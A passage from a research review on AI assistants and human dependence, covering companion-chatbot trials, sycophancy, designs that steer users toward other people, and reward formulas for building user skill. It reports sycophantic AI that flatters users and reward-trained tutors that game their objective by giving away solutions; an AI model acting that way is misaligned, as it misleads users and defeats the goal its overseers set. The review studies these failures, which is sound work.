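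In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano tested the stepping-stone hypothesis more directly. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

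After one and two weeks, the Replika group did report a stronger desire to connect, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game group. The difference was gone by the third week. The questions asked whether participants wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to at that moment, so the higher scores could mean either that the chatbot had made people more outgoing or that it had left them wanting real company.

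Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores did not support this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. Ten minutes a day also may not displace much other activity.

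### What happens when people stop

Heavier users are harder to study by experiment because researchers can't reasonably assign someone to a year of intense chatbot companionship. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those using chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same point, so chatbot use may have displaced time with people, or people may have used chatbots to compensate for having little of it.

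The best evidence on contact with other people comes from a study in which people stopped using AI assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 American ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI services.

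The 14-day group had slightly more in-person contact than the one-day group (0.18 standard deviations). They also became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after everyone could use AI again. Both groups worked about the same number of hours. The 14-day group's average increase in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, though the difference between the groups grew over the 14 days.

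About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Social conversation also makes up only a small fraction of what people do with general assistants, according to usage studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, including a companion study to Fang and colleagues' trial. Some participants said they had gone back to asking family members for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues. Our accountant may once have asked a colleague how to merge two spreadsheets and heard about their weekend as well. That doesn't mean she should give up her scripts, and her colleague may prefer fewer interruptions.

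These results support displacement, with some reservations. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own contact and loneliness, so some may have described the improvement they expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6. Estimates that allowed for the uneven dropout were similar. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described little or no change.

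A trial like this also can't show what a different kind of assistant would do. If ChatGPT had regularly suggested that people ask a colleague, giving it up might have made less difference.

### Conversations that leave less to say

An assistant can also affect how people feel about their friends without reducing the time they spend together. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no AI.

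People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The dissatisfaction seems to come partly from comparing the AI with other people. Users of the neutral AI felt clearly better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, while users of the sycophantic one felt almost equally understood by both.

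A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how this could begin. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, but they were larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners. So the man may be most likely to skip the conversation with his brother, who might have told him something he didn't want to hear.

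Myra Cheng, who led the earlier experiments on sycophancy and also worked on this study, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, and that some of this friction is good for relationships. The experiments suggest that an assistant meant to lead people towards others should avoid being the most agreeable listener they know. Cheng also worries that sycophantic AI weakens people's social skills, but the experiments don't show this.

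### Whether people act on suggestions

An assistant's suggestion to talk to a friend is only useful if the person follows it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. More than 60% said so even when the advice was demanding or hard to reverse.

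Their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, 60% of whom had also followed some advice. So an assistant may well be able to get people to do things, but doing them brought no lasting benefit beyond that of a chat about hobbies. The researchers did not test advice to see other people in particular, which might have worked better or worse than GPT-4o's mixture of advice.

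People may also overstate how much they follow advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to donate money after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They found the AI more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Giving to charity is very different from phoning a brother, but the experiment is a reason to check what people did and not only what they say they did.

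### Four behaviours to train

Zhao and colleagues want developers to design assistants that support contact between people. Trials so far haven't shown exactly how to do this, but four behaviours seem worth testing.

When the man pastes in his partner's messages, the assistant could ask whether he has talked to anyone else about this, and if he mentions his brother, what his brother thinks. It should probably ask early, before he feels he has talked about it enough. Fang and colleagues did not vary this behaviour, but they counted similar suggestions. The text version of ChatGPT suggested social activities in about 15% of its messages and reminded people of the value of human connection in 23%, more often than the voice versions did. Yet text users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time with it. Text and voice differ in many other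 ways, so this doesn't show that the suggestions failed. A general reminder that friends matter is also easier to ignore than a specific question about the man's brother.

The assistant could also help the user rehearse a conversation and then encourage him to have it. Suppose the man wants to tell his partner that he feels anxious when messages go unanswered. The assistant could help him find a first sentence, play the partner for a few turns, and then suggest that he try it that evening. If it kept going, the rehearsal might replace the real conversation, because he would feel that he had already dealt with the matter. A sycophantic model would also play the partner badly, because it would forgive him too quickly. None of the trials described here tested rehearsal. Guingrich and Graziano's participants chatted about whatever they liked, and nobody asked them to practise anything or to talk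 to someone afterwards.

Some designs bring the other person into the chat instead. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides two people with a close relationship through their shared memories. In a study of 48 people, it improved mood and sense of closeness more than a simpler chatbot that only prompted them for memories. Both groups used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether looking through a photo album together would have worked just as well. Still, it is one of the few studies to test how an AI affects the bond between two people.

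The third behaviour is following up. A few days after the rehearsal, the assistant could ask whether the conversation happened and how it went. If he says he put it off, it could ask what got in the way and suggest something smaller, such as telling his brother first. Luettgau and colleagues asked all their participants whether they had followed the advice, in order to measure the result, so we can't tell whether asking made a difference. A faint hint that it might comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who wondered whether loneliness fell in their comparison group because the daily questions felt caring. But if the assistant follows up too often, the man may say he had the conversation just to stop it asking.

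Finally, an assistant could point out a pattern of reliance. It could tell the man how many nights he has asked the same question, and that he has not mentioned talking to anyone else about his partner. Anderson and colleagues think an assistant that pushes back should briefly say why, connect the reason to goals the user has stated, and let the user overrule it. This approach requires memory of earlier conversations, which half of the participants' models had in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Memory alone made little difference to attachment and none to health, but the researchers did not have the models use it to point out users' reliance, so that remains to be tested.

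### People with nobody to turn to

When asked who else knows, some users will say nobody does. Telling them to talk to a friend would be useless and might well hurt them. The gains in Zhao and colleagues' trial may also depend on having a relative or colleague to ask, so they may not extend to someone who has neither.

For people like this, 15 minutes of relief is worth having, and a developer who took it away to encourage them to go out might leave them with nothing. But leaving things as they are may also carry some risk. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who already socialised little ended up socialising even less if the researchers had assigned them personal topics. The effect was small and came from one of many comparisons, so it may not replicate.

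An assistant could continue to keep such a person company while encouraging small interactions with other people rather than heart-to-hearts. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which even brief exchanges, such as greeting or thanking someone, improved people's mood and sense of belonging. The assistant might suggest a weekly class or a regular café, and ask the following week whether anyone there had said hello. Some people will still prefer the chatbot, and whether anyone should try to change their minds is a separate question.

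### People whose family is the danger

The four behaviours could do serious harm if the person at home is the problem. Suppose the man's partner reads his phone and flies into a rage when he talks to outsiders. Rehearsing an honest conversation with his partner, or getting a notification asking how it went, could then put him in danger. If the developer rewarded contact with family, the assistant would score well when he stopped confiding in it and went back to the partner he was afraid of.

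The assistant can't be sure whether his partner is dangerous or merely irritated. But before suggesting another such conversation, it could ask how his partner reacted to earlier ones and whether he feels safe. If either answer is worrying, it should help him reach someone outside the home, such as a friend his partner doesn't know well or a domestic abuse service. It shouldn't send reminders unless he has said they are safe to receive.

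A teenager whose parents would throw them out for being gay has a similar problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* suggests that people in marginalised gender groups may seek connection from chatbots because they have little support offline. A chatbot may be the only place where the teenager can safely talk about being gay for the first time, and the best person to tell next is probably not a parent. The trials described here mostly recruited general users and reported averages, so they could easily have missed harm to a few people for whom more contact with others was dangerous.

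### Referrals that feel like rejection

A user who has just confessed something painful may hear "have you talked to anyone about this?" as a polite way of ending the conversation. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their AI at the end of the month. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. This suggests that a cold manner can make parting from an AI more painful, although saying goodbye is different from being referred to someone else.

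Timing and tone may therefore matter as much as the suggestion. The assistant could first respond to what the man has told it, then ask about his brother, and carry on talking whether or not he likes the idea. If he says he doesn't want to involve anyone tonight, it can drop the subject and raise it another day. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance.

He might still rate the reply lower than one that never mentioned his brother, and training on such ratings would discourage the question. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging styles of AI, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it was the easiest to talk to and seemed to understand them best.

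## How could the aim be written as a training objective?

If the man rates a reply lower because it asked about his brother, a developer who still wants the assistant to ask about him has to reward something other than the man's rating. The new reward also has to account for changes in the user over time, which are partly caused by what the assistant does.

### Ten weeks of algebra

The simplest way to allow for this is to give the user a skill level. Each time the user asks for help, the assistant chooses how to respond, and its choice affects both how well the current task goes and the skill level the user brings to the next one.

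As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the student uses the assistant for ten weeks and can solve 40% of problems alone at the start. If the assistant answers at once, 95% of her homework is right each week, and by the end she can solve 50% alone. If it coaches her, only 75% of her homework is right, but she ends up able to solve 90% alone. A developer could add the two kinds of success together:

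Reward = weekly successes + w × final unassisted success

The weight w says how much her final ability counts compared with one week of correct homework.

| | Successes over ten weeks | Final unassisted success | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 5 | Reward if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 9.5 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Coaching | 7.5 | 0.90 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

Coaching leads to 2 fewer weekly successes but adds 0.4 to her final ability, so it scores higher only when w exceeds 5. The right w can't be learned in training, because it expresses what the developer cares about. One way to choose it is to count the later weeks in which she will have to do algebra alone. If she faces another school year of tests, w should be far above 5. For the accountant, w should be 0, and the assistant should just write the script.

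This reward has no term for how often she uses the assistant. If she found the assistant tiresome and closed it, it would lose the reward for weekly successes and gain nothing at the end unless she learned the algebra some other way.

The example treats the student's habits as fixed, but people also change how much they delegate to the AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models skill as growing with practice and decaying with delegation, and assumes that people delegate more when the AI's work seems to go better than their own. Two people who start out almost alike can end up with one skilled and the other reliant on the AI. AI help can raise a person's performance at first but later leave it lower than if they had never had AI. A more capable AI can make this outcome more likely, because delegating seems worthwhile for longer.

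These are mathematical results, and how often real people follow such a path is an open question. But they suggest that ten weeks could be too short, because a reward that stopped at week ten would not reflect a decline that began in week thirty.

### Scoring each reply

A developer can't observe a skill level directly and has to reward something visible instead. The text of the reply is the cheapest option. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, devised a score for emotional support that a program can calculate before the user has even read the reply:

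Score = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Four small language models each rate the reply on one of these qualities from 1 to 5. Manir and Oates chose the weights by hand and gave coercion the largest weight. The table uses invented ratings to apply the formula to three replies the man might get when he asks about his partner again.

| Reply | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | Score |
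|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him his partner obviously loves him and he can ask any time | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1.50 |
| Says the doubt sounds painful and asks how he could get through the next hour | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.15 |
| Warns him that he will drive his partner away if he keeps asking | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | −5.55 |

He might well give the first reply a thumbs-up. The formula needs a penalty for coercion because the third reply could also stop him from asking, by frightening him.

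To test the formula, Manir and Oates generated 2,000 artificial dialogues from templates. Some showed people repeatedly seeking reassurance, and others showed overprotection or pressure through fear and guilt. Each dialogue came with a description of the user's goals, boundaries and vulnerability. On 200 test dialogues, a small model trained to imitate good replies scored 0.16, and a version trained on pairs of better and worse replies scored 0.34. The best system scored 0.41 by drafting five replies and sending the highest-scoring one (reranking).

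The best system hardly changed dependency, which fell from 2.33 to 2.30 on the five-point scale. Coercion fell from 2.05 to 1.89, and because it is weighted heavily, that drop accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. The same four rating models chose the replies and graded them, so the chosen replies were almost certain to get better grades. In the only human check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the reranked one in 14, which could easily be chance.

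Even with better evidence, the dependency rating would still be a guess based on the wording of a reply. The developer couldn't use it to find out whether the man slept that night. If the raters were wrong about which replies make people dependent, training would make the assistant better at producing the wrong replies.

### Rewarding what happens later

A developer could instead check how the man is doing in a month. Credit assignment, or working out which replies helped, would be even harder in his case than in the student's, because the student has a test on Thursday. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal that could help, which differ greatly in cost.

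The easiest signal to collect is whether a reply shows behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. A reply to the man could earn credit for helping him live with not knowing, inviting him to see his partner's side, or sympathising without endorsing his suspicions. Manir and Oates's ratings are a signal of this kind. Someone still has to check whether people who get such replies do better later.

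A more expensive option is to train a model to predict, from the conversation so far, how things will turn out for the user. Suppose past users who decided to talk to a relative tended to report less regret a month later. The prediction would rise when the man decided to ring his brother, and the assistant could get credit that same night. The developer would first need to collect outcomes for many earlier users. The prediction could also reflect signs of doing well rather than causes of it, since people who ring their brothers may have been in less trouble to begin with.

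The most expensive method is to compare whole series of conversations and prefer the ones that left people with less regret or greater clarity. The developer then doesn't have to work out which reply made the difference. But each comparison takes weeks and shows only that one series went better than another, perhaps because of events in the users' lives that had nothing to do with the assistant. A developer would therefore need a great many comparisons.

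Anderson and colleagues would combine such signals in an opt-in mode. They would keep helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate targets, and set limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. They argue for this approach but do not test it.

Using predictions as rewards can go wrong if the assistant earns points when a prediction rises but loses none when it falls. It could then keep earning points from a user who repeatedly got worse and recovered. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem early on, when a simulated bicycle they had rewarded for moving towards its goal learned to ride in circles.

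Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The method is known as potential-based shaping, and the bonus for each step is:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the assistant takes action a, and s′ is the situation afterwards. The potential Φ is a number the developer assigns to each situation, such as a predicted test score. The discount γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Ng and colleagues proved that adding bonuses of this form never changes which strategy is best, and that no other form guarantees this without further assumptions.

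To see why, suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the student's predicted mark on Thursday's test. After the test there is nothing left to predict, so the developer sets Φ to 0.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's homework | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Tuesday's homework | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Wednesday's homework | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Thursday's test | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |

The bonuses add up to −0.40 whatever happens between Monday and Thursday, because every rise in the prediction is subtracted again by the end. Her actual mark, which the developer adds on Thursday, therefore still determines which way of helping was best. The bonuses just let the assistant learn on Monday that something probably worked.

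Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping can't correct a badly chosen goal. If the final reward were whether the student came back next month, accurate shaping bonuses would only help the assistant learn faster how to bring her back.

### Rewarding what people learn

A developer can measure a skill more easily than regret, by switching the assistant off and setting a test. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early experiment on rewarding an AI for improving people's skill. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each question, a program decided whether to show the AI's recommendation with a reason, only the reason, a button for requesting both, or nothing. Its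 reward was:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the participant answered the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answered a similar question correctly without AI. The weight λ serves the same purpose as w. When λ is 0, only current accuracy counts, and when λ is 1, only learning counts. In the ten-week example, coaching would score higher once λ passed about 0.83.

The program used offline reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from records of earlier sessions and didn't experiment on people as it went. The researchers first recorded 142 people receiving randomly chosen kinds of help. They could then trace each test answer back to the help that the person had received on that concept. To keep this simple, they gave each person only one kind of help per concept within a block of questions. An assistant in ordinary use couldn't separate the effects of different kinds of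 help so neatly.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the trained programs on 316 people in one experiment and 964 in another. The program trained for accuracy consistently improved accuracy. In the first experiment, participants who enjoy hard thinking got 75% right with it, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. The program trained for learning was less successful. Participants learned more from it than from the accuracy program only in the first experiment, and only if they were among those who enjoy hard thinking less. Even that group learned no more from it than from a program that always showed the recommendation and the reason.

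The researchers suggest that the signal was weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably taught people much. If so, a better reward alone wouldn't have helped, because there was no good teaching method for the program to discover.

A language model has far more ways to help, but training one takes thousands of practice conversations, each followed by a test. Researchers can rarely get that many from real students, so most have used another language model to play the student. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained on whether the simulated student got the next answer right. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) instead condensed the conversation into an estimate of the student's state and trained the tutor to plan for the outcome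 of the whole conversation.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor for how often the simulated student solved the problem after the conversation, with a penalty if other models judged the teaching poor. Without the penalty, the student's success rate rose by 36 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a large penalty, the tutor gave it away in only 5.4%, and the success rate rose by 21 points. The simulated student was tested on the same problem with the conversation still available to it. Our student could likewise solve Monday's equation with Monday's chat open without having learned any algebra.

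Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. Their simulated student had to solve a new problem of the same type and could see only what it had written itself, with the tutor's words hidden. They rewarded the tutor for the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

Gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.5. If success fell, the reward was negative and equal in size to the fall.

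When Macina and colleagues trained the tutor on the gain alone, it still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. The simulated student did about equally well whether it worked out the answer or copied it, so giving the solution away neither raised nor lowered the tutor's score, and training did not eliminate the behavior. The researchers therefore gave a fixed penalty to any conversation in which the tutor said something false or gave away the solution. With this penalty, the same small model gave away the solution in 31% of conversations. A larger model did so in 9%, though its rate had been no higher before training.

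The trained tutor also developed some good habits that nobody had asked for, such as asking the student to justify a step, which rose from 9% to 22% of its moves. But it stopped setting independent work, which is how a tutor would begin to reduce its help. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, and each training conversation covered only one. The simulated student also remembered nothing between conversations, so the tutor couldn't build lasting skill. To train a tutor to gradually reduce its help, a developer would probably need a simulated student that remembers and forgets over many lessons. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) proposes a reward that would suit such a student, since it counts both what a lesson adds and how well it strengthens the memory of old material.

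Macina and colleagues acknowledge that a language model lacks a human learner's feelings and limited working memory, so its gains may not carry over to people. Some related work has tested AI tutors with real learners. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a simulator trained to respond as chess students do. In a study with people, a tutor that learned from this simulator did better than one that learned from GPT-5.4 playing the student. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 33 people learned to race drones in a flight simulator. One coach's goal was how well people would eventually fly on their own. Those who had this coach improved their lap times and made fewer failed attempts than people with other AI coaches. A lap time is a much clearer measure than anything a developer could collect from the man.

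Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the longest trial, a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to choose practice problems rather than to train the tutor's replies. Their program works much like the ten-week example. It estimates how much each student has mastered, how fast they learn and how far they could get, partly from their chatbot conversations and code edits. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems and picks the one that should leave the student most capable. It assigns the first problem in that sequence, then plans again.

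All 770 students in the analysis had the same chatbot, and only the order of problems differed. On a final exam without any devices, students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those whose problems went from easy to hard. The advantage was 0.22 for beginners and almost nothing for students who already knew some Python. The Hechinger Report notes that the students were volunteers, so a class of less willing students might gain less. This is good evidence that a program that plans for later skill can improve how well people work unaided. It doesn't show that a developer can get the same result by training what an assistant says, and the study didn't test withdrawing the chatbot gradually.

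The students who learned more also spent more time on the platform, and the researchers think this engagement explains the gain. A reward for less use would have penalised the better program. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, found that improvement depended less on how often they asked for AI help than on whether they kept reasoning for themselves. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest leaving the amount of use out of the reward.

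### Rewarding influence

Rewards for learning need a test, and somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Some researchers have looked for a reward that works without knowing what the person wants. They call it empowerment, which in the technical sense means how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. They measure it with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

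Empowerment = max I(action; later state) = max [H(later state) − H(later state | action)]

H is uncertainty in bits, and "max" means the largest value across all the ways the person could choose among their actions. A switch that turns a lamp on or off gives a person 1 bit of influence. Four buttons give 2 bits if each does something different, and 0 bits if they all do the same thing.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train a coding assistant that suggests how to continue a program as someone types. When the next few words of code are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should type them. When the program could continue in several ways, the assistant should stop and let the programmer choose. CoMeT's developers had to list in advance which decisions to leave to the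 learner, whereas the new method, Empower, identifies such decisions automatically.

Empower uses a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of an existing program is, given the code before it. It multiplies these probabilities in order and stops before the product falls below a cut-off. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30. The running product is 0.98, then 0.95, 0.90 and 0.27. With a cut-off of 0.80, Empower keeps the first three pieces as an example of a good suggestion and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The assistant learns from thousands of such examples and needs no ratings.

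Predictability is only a rough stand-in for influence. It sets a mathematical upper limit on how much influence the next piece of code could have, but the actual influence may be lower. For example, a variable's name may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 18 people. Each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the Empower training, limited to short suggestions.

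| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People in the study preferred the assistant that did less, whereas students often dislike tutors that hold back, perhaps because Empower left out guesses about what its users wanted, while a tutor withholds something students have asked for. The study was small and used only competition-style problems.

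Nobody tested whether the 18 people could program any better afterwards, and the reward gives little reason to expect that they could. Suppose the accountant can ask her assistant for any of eight scripts and always gets the one she wants. She has 3 bits of influence over her spreadsheets with the assistant and none without it. Training that maximises her influence with the assistant present would not reward increasing her influence without it. That suits the accountant, but an assistant could score just as well with the student while the student's algebra got worse.

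The measure also counts influence over other people. If the assistant wrote messages that always made the man's partner reply at once, he would have more control over his evenings, but he might be more anxious than ever on the first night without the assistant.

A developer could try to reward the assistant for how much influence people would have with it switched off. But to calculate that for the student, the developer would have to test which equations she can solve alone.

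The four designs compare as follows:

| What the developer rewards | What the developer has to observe | When the signal arrives | Tests on people over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply | The reply, and ideally a description of the user | At once | None. One person compared 24 pairs of replies for Manir and Oates |
| Later outcomes | How users are doing after the conversations, such as whether they regret a decision | Days to months later, or sooner with a model that predicts the outcome | None. Anderson and colleagues propose this design |
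| Learning | Answers to new problems without the assistant | Minutes later with simulated students, up to months later with a real exam | Single sessions by Buçinca and colleagues, and five months by Chung and colleagues for choosing problems but not for training replies |
| Influence | Programs that someone has already written, and a model that predicts the next piece | At once | None. Eighteen people each had one session with the assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained |

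## How could growing independence be measured?

The easiest way for a developer to judge whether people need its assistant less is to check the usage log, which is free and covers every user but doesn't show why people leave. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in March and 300 of them have stopped using it by June. Of those 300, 100 have learned what they needed, 120 have moved to a rival and 80 have given up on what they were trying to do. All 300 appear in the log as inactive accounts.

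If 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users left and only 100 of them had learned what they needed, a developer who counted every departure as a success would be wrong about the other 200. The developer could also mistake a worse assistant for a better one. If a new version lectured people, 400 of the next 1,000 might leave, of whom 100 had learned what they needed, 190 had moved to a rival and 110 had given up. Departures would rise by a third, but no more people would have learned what they needed.

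Asking people why they left helps, but those who did well are probably the most willing to answer. If 60% of the learners, 30% of those who switched and 20% of those who gave up reply, 54% of the 112 respondents will report success, although only 33% of all the people who left succeeded.

Researchers also have to decide how to count people who stop using chatbots. By the time Zhang and colleagues surveyed their 439 Character.AI users again, 108 had stopped. They counted these people as having zero use, then repeated the analysis without them, and their main conclusions held. That was enough for studying how chatbot use relates to well-being, but researchers measuring independence would need to know why people stopped.

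### Taking the assistant away

A more reliable method is to take the assistant away and see how people manage. The developer first tests volunteers without any assistant, then randomly assigns them to the current version or to one trained to build independence. After ten weeks, say, it switches both versions off for a set period and tests everyone again. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the versions. A third group that never had an assistant would show whether even the better version left people less capable than having none.

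Two published trials have each done one part of this. Bastani and colleagues gave students an exam without AI, and Zhao and colleagues blocked AI for two weeks.

Removing a tool suddenly can distort the result, because people may do badly when the loss annoys or distracts them. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions that participants had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. However, the researchers did not pay for correct answers, so some people may have skipped problems they could have solved. Rewards make it easier to tell whether people can't do something or just don't feel like it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) rewarded people for answering questions about a work task after they had lost the AI. For one question, they had to explain the root cause of the problem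 to a boss who hadn't yet read their email.

Both of those studies tested people straight away, which mainly shows what they can do while the task is fresh. A later test shows what they have kept, but the delay also gives them time to forget, learn from someone else or leave the study. The best delay depends on when the person will need the ability. For the student, that could mean a test on Thursday and another at the end of term.

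Some effects may also take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who went 14 days without AI felt no more competent or in control of their lives than the comparison group when the break ended. Two weeks later, they scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher on both measures. They had resumed using AI by then, so this was a delayed effect of the break and doesn't show how they would have felt if they had stayed off AI.

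### Who is left at the end

Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable if researchers later exclude more people from one than the other. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, a pretest excluded about 12% of each group, and the difference in later scores was smaller than in the first.

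Dropout can have the same effect over several months. Suppose 100 students get each version. With the current version, 80 take the final test and average 60%. With the new one, only 60 take it, and they average 70%. If all the missing students would have scored 40%, the averages for all 100 students would be 56% and 58%, and the new version's advantage would shrink from 10 points to 2. The developer should therefore pay people to take the final test whether or not they kept using the assistant, and try hardest to reach those who stopped.

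Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Anyone who found that prospect unbearable would have stayed out of the trial, and a developer would most want to measure dependence in those people. A trial could recruit more of them by taking the assistant away for just one day at first and giving it back early to anyone in serious distress. The developer should record each time this happens as a result, because it shows that the person couldn't manage without the assistant.

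### New problems and old ones

If the student's homework included 5x − 7 = 2x + 8, a test containing the same equation might only measure her memory. A new equation, such as 4x − 3 = x + 9, shows whether she has learned the procedure. A harder test, called a transfer test, checks whether she recognises the same problem in words. For example, one phone plan costs $4 a gigabyte with a $3 discount, another costs $9 plus $1 a gigabyte, and she has to find the number of gigabytes at which they cost the same. She could solve the new equation and still fail the transfer test.

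A developer should report the results separately, since a version of the assistant could improve one and not the other. The developer should also keep the test questions out of the assistant's training, or the assistant may coach her on those questions.

For the accountant, the developer could check whether the month-end accounts still go out on time during the two weeks without the assistant. She doesn't need a programming test, and the office passes if a colleague can run the scripts she has already saved.

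### What a trial would cost

As a rule of thumb, a study comparing two versions of an assistant needs about 16/d² people per version, where d is the difference the researchers hope to detect, in standard deviations. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, later scores differed by 0.2, and detecting a difference of that size would take 400 people per version. Zhao and colleagues lost 29% of their participants by the last follow-up, so a developer expecting similar losses would need to recruit about 1,150 people in total. Paying each of them $80 to go two weeks without AI would cost roughly $92,000. Detecting a difference half as large would quadruple both the number of people and the cost.

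A large AI company could easily afford this trial. Time is a bigger obstacle, because ten weeks of use, two weeks without the assistant and a later test take at least three months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The trial would still show whether a training method works, but the company couldn't use it to decide whether to release a model next week.

Studying existing records is quicker than running an experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compared maths problems that AI can answer easily with those it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The records cover far more time than most experiments, but without random assignment it is harder to be sure that AI caused the differences.

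### Measuring decisions

Developers can't grade decisions about a relationship or a career against known correct answers, but they can check whether people's confidence in their predictions matches what happens. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The Brier score measures this by averaging (p − o)², where p is the probability the person gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

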